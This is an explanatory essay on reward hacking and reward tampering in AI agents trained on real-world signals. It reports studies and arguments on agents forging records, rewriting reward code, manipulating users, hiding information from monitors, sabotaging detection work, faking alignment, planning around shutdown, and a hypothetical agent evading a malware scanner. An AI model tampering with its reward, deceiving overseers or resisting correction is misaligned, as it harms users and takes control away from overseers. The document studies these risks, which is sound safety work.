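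Scientists have used air samples to check the emissions that countries report. Starting in 2015, China and India, which make most of the world's HCFC-22, ran programmes to cut HFC-23. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, calculated that these programmes should have cut global emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017, but air samples showed that emissions had risen. They peaked at about 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and fell to 14,000 in 2023, still five times the total countries reported for 2021, according to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*. An agent rewarded for lowering the reported figure would have appeared to succeed. The discrepancy does not prove deliberate false reporting, since other sources may explain a small and uncertain part of it, and the gap has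 narrowed since 2019, according to UNEP's *SAP Report on HFC 23*.

Monitoring has worked better against CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer and warms the climate. In 2018, air measurements revealed new emissions, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. By 2019, global emissions had fallen sharply. For carbon dioxide, satellites can now detect plumes from some large power stations, so regulators can check what individual plants report. These readings could help audit an agent, but they are too infrequent to be used as a reward for each of its actions.

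### Lower emissions at any price

Even a perfect count of emissions would leave out most of what people value. The lockdowns of 2020 show how much people can lose while emissions fall. Corinne Le Quéré and colleagues estimated that daily global emissions in early April 2020 were 17 per cent below the 2019 average, as governments closed workplaces and people stopped travelling. Over the year, fossil emissions fell by about 5 per cent, or 2 billion tonnes.

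The same year, the International Labour Organization estimated that the world lost working hours equivalent to 255 million full-time jobs, and most of the world's schools closed for weeks or months. The pandemic caused some of these losses directly, so they are not simply a consequence of cutting emissions. But an agent rewarded for reducing emissions would have had reason to favour keeping factories shut and aircraft grounded. When activity resumed in 2021, emissions returned to nearly their previous level.

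This would have been hard to detect in the carbon dioxide level, because two billion tonnes is about 0.26 ppm, or roughly half the standard deviation of the yearly rise. The level still rose by more than 2 ppm in 2020.

Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes productivity and economic indicators, so designers could reward economic output alongside lower emissions. They would then have to decide how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a job is worth. The agent would still have little reason to keep schools open, because a year of missed school would barely affect that year's output.

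## When would an agent change the reading instead of the world?

Ambulance staff, Chicago teachers and Wells Fargo employees tampered with records because they knew what the numbers were for. An AI agent could do the same only if it could reach the measuring system and its training favoured interfering with it. Agents with grounded rewards can reach that system more easily than agents that play games. No move on a Go board alters the program that scores the game, but a health agent that manages files on its user's phone may be able to change the data that determines its reward. Researchers disagree much more about whether training would favour tampering than about whether agents could gain access.

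### The sensor, the program and the person

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, drew causal diagrams to work out when an agent gains by tampering. An arrow in such a diagram means that one thing can influence another. For a fitness assistant rewarded for steps and for the user's own reports, several routes lead from an action to the reward:

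- suggestion → the user walks more → step reading → reward
- edit to the app's records → step reading → reward
- edit to the program that computes the reward → reward
- pressure on the user → the user's report → reward

The designer intended only the route through the user's walking. If no route runs from the agent's actions through an object to the agent's reward, the agent gains nothing by influencing that object. A route shows only that the agent might gain, because an arrow marks a possible influence without showing its size. The diagrams can therefore rule out an incentive to tamper but cannot prove that one exists.

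Tampering with a sensor or record leaves the reward program intact but supplies it with false information. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite navigation, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. They count this as tampering if the agent changes the relationship between the world and the reading beyond what the designer allowed for. Under this test, a robot with a camera may turn its head but not tape a picture over the lens.

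An agent could tamper with the program that turns readings into reward. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, so a capable enough agent could set its own score from inside the game. Everitt and colleagues compare this to experiments in the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains, and did so obsessively, neglecting food and sleep.

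A user can affect an agent's reward in two ways. If the user's report that a headache has eased counts towards the reward, an agent that pressures the user into a cheerful answer corrupts an input, much as a false sensor reading does. If the user's feedback also changes the reward program, as Silver and Sutton propose, an agent that manipulates the user influences what it will be rewarded for later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that an agent might coerce or harm people in this position, and Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, gives the extreme case of kidnapping their families. Everitt and colleagues cite a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to get more likes, which would be a milder version.

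A better measure can stop gaming, but it doesn't help when the agent controls the signal. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out that this problem requires a system in which the agent cannot gain that control.

### Judging future plans by the present reward program

Everitt and colleagues describe a remedy that they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Let S₁, S₂ and so on be the states of the world at successive steps, and let Θ₁, Θ₂ and so on (theta) be the versions of the reward program in force at those steps. An ordinary agent planning at step 1 maximises

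R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …

where R(S; Θ) is the reward that version Θ gives to state S. An agent with the remedy maximises

R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …

If an agent predicts what each plan would do to the world but scores every future state with its current reward program, it gains nothing by rewriting that program.

Suppose the program gives a fitness assistant one point per 1,000 steps. The user walks 3,000 steps a day without help and 8,000 with good coaching. The table compares three plans over thirty days.

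| Plan | Points for an ordinary agent | Points for an agent that uses the present program |
|---|---|---|
| Coach the user to 8,000 steps a day | 240 | 240 |
| Rewrite the program to give 100 points a day | 3,000 | 90 |
| Add 12,000 false steps a day to the records | 450 | 450 |

The remedy makes rewriting the program much worse than coaching, but forging the records still scores much better than coaching. The formula assumes that the program receives the true state of the world, while a real program receives readings. The present program gives false steps the same points as real ones, so the agent can still gain by tampering with sensors and records.

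An agent with this remedy may also resist having its reward corrected. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent should collect diamonds but its program mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the program if the agent walks past. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because its present program rewards rocks. An agent that plans as if its present reward will guide all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds.

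For that second design, Everitt and colleagues show that the agent has no incentive to influence the program if the reward depends only on the state of the world and the program affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second condition could fail if people can inspect the program, since an agent might then gain by altering it to look more cooperative.

A separate remedy has been proposed for manipulation of the people whose feedback shapes the reward. The agent would maximise the reward function that its user would have arrived at if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Manipulating the user cannot change that reward function. But the agent has to estimate it, and may ignore a genuine correction if it predicts that the user would not have made it under the harmless policy.

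The most practical of their proposals against false readings bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An assistant that has forged 12,000 steps has good evidence that its user did not take them, so a reward computed from its beliefs would not rise. This works only if the reward program can read those beliefs accurately and the agent sometimes receives evidence about whether the task is done. Reading the beliefs of a large neural network is a difficult research problem, and an agent could learn to hold beliefs that the program misreads.

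Agents have less incentive to falsify readings that they also use for their own decisions. An assistant that falsifies a user's sleep data, for example, loses information it needs to give useful advice. This deterrent disappears if the reward comes from a separate source that the agent has no other use for, such as an exam mark sent only to the training system.

### The argument that a capable agent would prefer the signal

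Everitt and colleagues ask what an agent would gain by tampering. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) go further in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, arguing that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper even if the measure were perfect.

In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera reads. All the agent's past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so the agent cannot tell from them which of the two its future rewards will follow. It could find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would match the paper, and from then on it would try to control what the camera sees.

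A health agent would also be unsure whether its reward depends on the user's heart or on the number in a database. Suppose it starts out thinking the heart is 99 times more likely. After a thousand accurate readings, the odds would still be 99 to 1, because both explanations predict the same rewards when the readings are accurate. If the agent altered one entry, it would learn that its reward depends on the database, because that is what the reward program reads.

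Cohen and colleagues set out six premises. Four lead the agent to prefer the signal:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations for what it observes, including explanations of where its reward comes from.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts on the result.
- It has no strong initial bias towards the explanation its designers prefer.
- An experiment that separates the two explanations costs little.

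Two more turn that preference into a danger to people:

- An agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably find some way to take control of its reward, unless there is a theoretical reason why it cannot.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably defeat people who try to stop it.

Cohen and Hutter argue that an agent that controls its camera can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, accidents and human interference. They conclude that such an agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, and that people would lose.

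The premise about cheap experiments depends on oversight as well as on the agent. Suppose honest coaching earns 0.6 a day and control of the signal would earn 1. If the agent gives a 1 per cent chance to the explanation that reward follows the signal, and counts the next 1,000 days equally, the expected gain from finding out is

0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4

A one-day test loses the agent at most 0.6 in reward, so the test is worth it. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that the developers notice and shut the agent down, the expected loss from that is 0.01 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 6, and the test is no longer worth it. Good monitoring can therefore deter such tests, at least until the agent becomes good enough at avoiding detection.

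An agent's attitude to risk also affects whether it tampers with the reading. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), an earlier paper by Cohen and Hutter, describes an agent that judges each action by the worst outcome that any of its plausible explanations predicts. One of those explanations is that its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are. Tampering would not satisfy them, so the agent gives it a low value and never tests it.

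The premise about initial bias looks weakest for agents in closed worlds. A program that has only seen chess positions can explain its rewards by the rules of chess, and would need a far more complicated theory to account for the computer that stores its score. By contrast, an agent that manages a user's calendar, messages and health records already needs a model of the devices that carry its reward.

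### Turner's objection

Cohen and colleagues' premises presuppose an agent that chooses actions by predicting how much reward they will bring. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) denies that reinforcement learning will generally produce such an agent. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations preceded it, and the trained agent need not represent reward as a goal.

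Turner describes a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While it works, the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so each press strengthens those computations. Suppose the robot later discovers that the button drives its training. If it pressed the button, that would reinforce button-pressing, but nothing in its past has trained it to value reinforcement. If it has come to value tidy rooms, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would turn it into a robot that no longer tidies. Turner thinks this is also why most people avoid addictive drugs that they know would feel good.

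This robot resembles the agent that Everitt and colleagues propose as a remedy, which judges plans by its current goals. They would build that property in, while Turner expects something like it to arise from ordinary training.

Turner disputes the common argument that training should produce agents that aim at reward because it selects for high reward. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who care about food, friends and children. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably comes with it. If a robot earns reward only by filling the bin, training equally favours a robot that cares about bins and one that cares about reward.

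Cohen responds that some tasks can only be done well by working out what earns reward. An agent that must play an unfamiliar video game fifty times has to form theories about what raises the score, test them and act on the best one. An agent that learns to do this in games may well do it elsewhere. Silver and Sutton's design seems to need this skill, because each user would have a different reward function that changes over time.

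Turner's argument is about methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world, and he says the choice of method may affect what an agent comes to value. Silver and Sutton's agents would instead plan with a world model. Turner also says he had not analysed training that starts from a language model. Such a model has been trained on a lot of text about reinforcement learning and may already produce thoughts about reward that further training could strengthen. He has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022.

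Turner's argument also gives little reassurance about tampering that an agent discovers by accident. Suppose a fitness assistant with access to the step records accidentally enters one day's walk twice and gets double the reward. Training then makes double entries more likely, whether or not the agent has any concept of reward. He grants this for a robot that bumps into its reward button early in training, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

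### What models learn when they can cheat

A model can seek reward without hacking it, because reward-seeking is a motive and reward hacking is a behavior. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, illustrates the difference with a model that notices it could cheat on a coding task but does the work properly because it reasons that the grader would probably catch it. We therefore can't tell from a low rate of cheating whether a model is honest or merely careful. Conversely, a well-known boat-racing agent hacked its reward by circling endlessly to collect points, though it had no concept of a grader.

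Learning to cheat can change a model's behaviour well beyond the task. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about possible cheats, either in its prompt or in extra training documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from the company's real training process, chosen because models could cheat in them. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including pretending to share its developers' aims and cooperating with malicious users. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

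Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, even though the model continued to cheat. The wider misbehaviour therefore seems to come partly from the model learning to see itself as a system that breaks rules. Because the researchers supplied the cheats and picked vulnerable environments, the experiment does not show how often this would happen unprompted. But it does suggest that a health agent rewarded for false records could learn a general tendency to break rules, which would be worse than learning only to falsify records.

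Those cheats mostly produced incorrect work that passed its tests. There is less evidence on models rewriting the reward program itself. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained a model on a series of tasks that offered progressively more serious ways to cheat. They then gave it a task where it could edit the code that computed its reward, and it did so in well under 1 per cent of trials. That fits Turner's view that models rarely pursue the signal itself, though the model was much weaker than today's.

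### Do models act on what they think the grader wants?

A model that aims to help and a model that aims for a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts about what different parties prefer, and trained models on them instead of putting the preferences in a prompt, which a capable model might recognise as a test.

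One copy of the model learned, for example, that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy learned the opposite. Højmark and colleagues then compared how often the two copies used the style:

gap = rate when the grader favours the style − rate when users favour it

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The two parties' preferences must conflict, because in early trials with only one party, a model that learned what the grader liked sometimes inferred that users liked it too. Following the grader therefore did not show what the model cared about.

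To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measurement correctly identified which party each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to OpenAI's o3 at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided more and more with the grader as training went on, while its preferences between the other parties changed little. In one test with higher stakes, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

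| Stage of training | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded. An evaluator who tested it only under a grader that rewarded honesty would have concluded that training had improved it.

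Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to reward hack raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. This links reward hacking to sensitivity to the grader, at least in coding.

Højmark and colleagues review signs that newer models also pay attention to how they are graded. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including cases where the model never mentioned grading in its written reasoning. METR, which evaluates AI models, recorded its highest cheating rate for any public model when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol with one of its standard set-ups.

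All the main results come from coding, where training pressure is strong and tests provide clear clues about what earns reward. Højmark and colleagues caution that the same model might behave differently in conversation. They also cannot rule out that some feature of the invented documents pushed the models towards one party. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That study was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so the null result limits how far the original finding generalises but does not overturn it.

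### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever was already happening in the model. Researchers have begun to turn that idea into mathematics. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread through a population. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is in one round of training is

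ΔT = Cov(w, T) / w̄

where T is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it does not, w is how strongly training reinforces the attempt, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two rise together. The paper tested the equation on small language models.

Suppose a model considers what the grader will reward in 1 per cent of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the rest. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success, the habit's share rises to about 1.2 per cent after one round. Its odds grow by a fifth each round, so it appears in half of all attempts after about 25 rounds. If the model never thinks about the grader, T is always 0, so the covariance is 0 and training cannot strengthen the habit. Turner makes this point with the robot and its button, and it explains why starting from a language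 model matters so much.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, generalises this approach to separate the training pressures that spread a trait. Its framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, a greater variety of environments favours strategies that work across many of them, such as reward-seeking.

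Varied training can favour reward-seeking over specialised habits. If a model's 10,000 training attempts are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a habit useful for only one kind gets about 1,000 chances to grow stronger. With 1,000 kinds, it gets about ten. In both cases, asking "what will the grader reward?" can help in all 10,000 attempts. *Physics of RL* explores this in a deliberately simple mathematical model, where reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

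Turner wrote in 2022 that broad training might reinforce thoughts about reward on many tasks at once. He added that it selects just as hard for agents that do the rewarded activities, such as solving the maze or writing the sonnet. A general wish to do what the user asked would also work across tasks, so variety alone does not determine whether training produces a helpful model or a reward-seeking one. When the reward is wrong, the two behave differently, and the reward-seeking model scores higher. Training one agent on step counts, exam marks, sales and sleep would provide a lot of variety and many imperfect rewards.

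### Every reading reaches the agent through something

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen points out that any number has to reach the agent through some physical system. He sees no real difference between pointing a camera at a magic box and sending economic data over the internet. Silver and Sutton's contrast between grounded rewards and human prejudgement can make grounding sound more direct than this.

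| Reward | What it passes through | Who might notice a false value |
|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate | Watch, phone app, company database | The user, with a second device |
| Spanish exam mark | Examiner, exam board's records, tutor's copy | The exam board |
| Profit | Bank, accounting software | The owner, on checking the bank account |
| Carbon dioxide level | Observatory, published file, agent's copy | Climate scientists |
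| Headache relief | The user's memory and words | Only the user |

The last step between a measurement and the reward is often the easiest to tamper with. Falsifying the world's carbon dioxide record would mean deceiving several independent networks of air monitors, but an agent would only need to change the copy that its own reward program reads. The reward would then be false even though the scientists' data stayed correct. Similarly, an agent rewarded for profit might be unable to alter a bank's ledger but easily able to alter the owner's accounting software.

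Tampering is easier to detect when the reward is a real-world measurement. A step count or bank balance has a true value that someone can measure again, whereas an expert's opinion of a piece of advice has no such value to check it against. A developer could compare the agent's copy with the original source, keep that source on systems the agent cannot write to, and audit the readings with a second device. These checks work best for measurements of money and the atmosphere, and worst for pain, hunger and pleasure, where the user's report is the only record.

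An agent can also favour the signal over the task without breaking into anything. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), researchers rewarded simulated agents for keeping body-like needs satisfied, with a cap on the reward from each need. By the end of their runs, the agents had relieved their needs but left the task unsolved, although solving it was the best policy in every setting the researchers checked. Silver and Sutton include hunger, pleasure and pain among their possible reward signals. A health agent rewarded for low reported pain could learn to recommend whatever dulls the pain fastest and leave the injury untreated, while its user truthfully reports that the pain has gone.

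## What do long horizons add to the risk?

A fitness assistant with a longer horizon can recommend a hard workout instead of an easy day. Silver and Sutton want agents to have this kind of patience and accept that a useful step may be "detrimental in the short term". The same patience also makes it worthwhile for an agent to pursue some harmful schemes that a short-sighted agent would never start.

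### When a costly scheme starts to pay

With a discount factor of γ per day, a reward of 1 every day forever has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). This is the effective horizon, roughly the number of days ahead the agent takes into account. It is 50 days when γ is 0.98 and 100 days when γ is 0.99.

Suppose a scheme costs an agent 1 unit of reward a day for 30 days and then adds 0.5 a day for ever. Its return is

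(1.5γ³⁰ − 1) / (1 − γ)

The scheme has a positive return only if γ³⁰ is greater than 2/3, which requires a horizon longer than about 75 days. The return is about −9 at γ = 0.98, so the agent declines the scheme, and about 11 at γ = 0.99, so it accepts.

A plan that accepts early losses for later gains could be a training program that exhausts its user for a month and then makes them fitter, or a shop agent's plan to sell below cost until a rival closes and then raise prices. If both plans produce the same rewards over time, no discount factor will make an agent accept the training program and reject the pricing plan.

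A longer horizon also gives an agent more to lose from being switched off. An agent that earns a reward of 1 a day loses a discounted return of 100 when γ = 0.99 and 1,000 when γ = 0.999. Byrnes argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a good enough planner will prepare for correction by its programmers as it would for any other obstacle. He accepts that programmers can switch off and fix a misbehaving agent today, but expects this to fail once agents can plan around it. He offers no experiment to show when that would happen.

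Coding agents provide some evidence that longer tasks leave more room for reward hacking. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how far an agent's validation score overstates the quality of the program it wrote. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks needing fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks needing more than 25,000. More capable models had smaller gaps. These results concern task length, not the discount factor used in training, so they support the argument only indirectly.

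### Harm that arrives after the reward

Now suppose the same scheme also does harm worth 2 units a day, starting after five years.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Return without the later harm | Return with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 days | −9 | −9 |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 11 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 days | 456 | 134 |
| 0.9995 | 2,000 days | 955 | −650 |

Agents with horizons between about 75 and 1,250 days accept the harmful scheme. At shorter horizons the initial loss outweighs the gain, and at longer ones the later harm does. Extending an agent's horizon from two months to a year could therefore make it more dangerous, while extending it to six years could make it safer.

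A longer horizon can prevent some harms, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives clickbait as an example. A recommender system that plans one step ahead always shows clickbait because it gets the most immediate engagement, but one that plans further ahead avoids it because disappointed users engage less later. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

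A longer horizon discourages harm only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. An agent rewarded for how long its user sleeps may recommend sedatives, and it loses no reward when the user falls and breaks a hip unless the injury also shortens their sleep. The agent must also be able to predict the harm. If it learns only from its own experience, it has no evidence of a harm that takes five years to appear until five years have passed.

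The measurement can also become less meaningful while the agent works, as maths scores did in the school district that Daniel Koretz studied. Suppose each unit of the proxy is worth 1 per cent less to the user every day. The agent still multiplies future rewards by 0.99 for each day of delay, but the user's benefit is multiplied by 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. In the original example, without the later harm, the agent would expect to gain 11 from the scheme while the user would lose 9.

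### When the agent changes what people want

Over months of interaction, an agent can also change the preferences it is supposed to serve. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to increase her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging a better diet does. So it supports her old eating habits, and Alice ends up sincerely satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her when she made the request.

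Their simplest numerical example is a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. The first exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a believer who values each further exposure at +100. A system that plans two steps ahead breaks even, and one that plans three or more steps ahead gains by converting him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person's preferences can change once and cannot change back. If the changed person would give the agent a higher average reward in the long run than it could get by leaving them alone, changing them is the best policy over a long enough horizon, because the permanent gain eventually outweighs the temporary initial loss of reward. A short horizon can remove this incentive but can create others, as with clickbait.

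Judging the agent by what the person wanted at the start doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when the agent learns his preferences, the agent has an incentive to keep him believing them. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent rewarded for fulfilling his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

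They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either allows harmful influence in some cases or is so cautious that it can rule out nearly all useful action. One of their own proposals allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to the agent doing nothing. In the Bob example, this rule allows the agent only to do nothing. Such caution would be a serious drawback for a tutor or a therapy agent, because people use them partly to change themselves.

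### Limiting the agent to one step

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed shortening the horizon to a single step and letting a person supply the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* (short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), train an agent to maximise

r = immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. This is like setting γ to 0 and adding the forecast to each step's reward. Tomorrow's reward no longer reinforces today's action, so training gives the agent no reason to prepare a trick today that pays off tomorrow. MONA is meant to prevent hacks that need several steps, even if the overseer would not recognise them.

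Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same reward signals, so the difference in results came from the horizon.

In the first environment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests. In one case the tests only checked an empty input list, so a program that always returned an empty list passed. The model earned high rewards but did badly on hidden tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on the hidden tests. The researchers had prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it, which makes the set-up somewhat artificial.

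In a loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe identical finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then used the tone to decide. The monitor almost never detected this. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

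The last environment was a small grid world with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the task when it sees this happen. The agent can tamper with this measurement by blocking the camera with one box, which lets it push in both and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original team's data that an ordinary neural-network agent hacked the reward 91.5 per cent of the time and did the intended task 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent.

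### Follow-up tests

The MONA researchers later used their method to train an agent that already blocked the camera, and the agent stopped doing so. They also discovered that they had accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality in one loan experiment, yet it still hid the information. They suspect that earlier safety training had made it reluctant to mention nationality, so the monitor may not have caused the concealment.

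Whether MONA prevents hacking depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with the result that a frozen copy of the model achieved from each summary. The agent learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and the hacking returned. They conclude that approval must not depend on the actual outcomes of the agent's actions.

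To test an imperfect overseer in the camera environment, Heath replaced the ideal forecasts with small statistical models that had learned from examples to predict good and bad behaviour. The best agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. The agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most results came from a single run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, so his experiment doesn't show that imperfect approval is safe.

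MONA also does not prevent some hacks. An agent can still cheat within one step, for example by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect, or gain reward by misleading the overseer about an action's likely consequences. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make each step small enough for people to judge, which would be difficult for an agent that can do a day's work between check-ins.

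### The plans nobody foresees

The DeepMind team acknowledges that MONA would probably prevent an agent from learning something like "Move 37", which AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would not have approved it.

This is the kind of discovery that Silver and Sutton want from grounded rewards. MONA's approval is a prejudged reward, so it brings back the ceiling on performance that they object to. Farquhar and colleagues consider such discoveries too risky when the reward may be wrong. In Go, a surprising plan that wins is a good plan, because the rules define winning exactly. If a surprising health plan lowers resting heart rate for a year, the lower rate doesn't show whether the plan improved the user's health or only the reading, as some heart drugs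 do.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on how good the reward is. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems because they think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking before it causes catastrophic harm. They worry about future agents that learn to avoid detection. They describe an agent rewarded for profit that discovers it can make money by emailing ransomware, then learns to compress the malicious code so that its developers' scanner misses it.

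A compromise is to count real rewards for a limited number of days and use a forecast for everything after that. Suppose an agent counts 60 days of rewards equally. The scheme in the earlier example loses 30 units and earns back 15 in that time, so the agent accepts it only if the overseer's forecast adds more than 15. A doctor's forecast might be high enough to approve the training plan, while an overseer who understood the price war could reject it. In the grid world, longer horizons generally improved performance but made hacking more common. Better forecasts made good behaviour possible with a shorter horizon.

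### Predicting slow results from early ones

Designers could also shorten the wait for long-term results by predicting them statistically. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, explains that a single reward at the end gives a sparser and noisier signal for each step as the task gets longer. Researchers are therefore developing ways to reward intermediate steps. Each intermediate reward is another proxy, and someone has to decide how much weight to give it.

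*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for choosing those weights from data. It combines an experiment that shows how a programme affects several early outcomes with separate records that show how those outcomes relate to the long-term result. The surrogate index is a prediction of a person's long-term result from their early outcomes and background, based on those records.

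Suppose the goal of a Spanish course is fluency two years later. In past records, each extra point on a vocabulary test goes with 0.2 points of later fluency, and each extra point on a speaking test goes with 0.6. If a new course raises vocabulary by 5 points and speaking by 2, the predicted gain in fluency is

5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training experiment with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term outcomes from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three other sites. With six quarters of employment, earnings and benefits data, their estimate came close to the programme's measured long-term effect. For average employment rates, the estimate also had 35 per cent less statistical uncertainty than one based on the full nine years.

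The method's key assumption is that the early outcomes capture the programme's full effect on the long-term result, a condition Prentice proposed for surrogate endpoints in medicine. Athey and colleagues add that the relationship between early and late outcomes must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment. Researchers cannot test either assumption with the new experiment's data while it has no long-term results.

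A surrogate index predicts a long-term outcome from short-term measurements, and its predictions can become less accurate when an agent optimises it. Suppose an index predicts fluency from vocabulary and speaking scores, and a tutor drills word lists until its pupils gain 20 vocabulary points and no speaking points. The index predicts a gain of 4 points in fluency. But pupils with large vocabularies in the old records may have learned their words by talking to people, which the new pupils have not done, so the prediction may be too high. Athey and colleagues make a similar point about advertising. If past advertisements were informative, clicks may predict purchases well until someone runs clickbait. Adding time spent on the website to the index reduces this error, and using several tests reduces the problem of teaching to one test. These additions help someone evaluating a fixed programme,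 but an agent rewarded for clicks and time on the site can look for ways to raise both without selling anything.

Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indices that have matched long-term results across several studies. If six quarters of data predict long-term results for many job-training programmes, researchers could reasonably rely on them for another programme of the same kind. A tutor that invents a new way of teaching Spanish has no such record, so someone would still have to wait two years to find out whether its pupils can speak the language.

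## Can user feedback correct the reward in time?

Silver and Sutton don't expect designers to get the reward right at the start, so they propose adjusting the reward function as users report how satisfied they are. A pupil unhappy with a Spanish course could then complain in the second week, long before anyone can test fluency.

### Two levels of learning

Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, because one learning process runs inside another. They describe it without formulas, but a simple version is easy to write down. Suppose a fitness assistant's reward adds up scores for heart rate, sleep and steps, each multiplied by an adjustable weight:

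r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Call the set of weights w. The two levels are then

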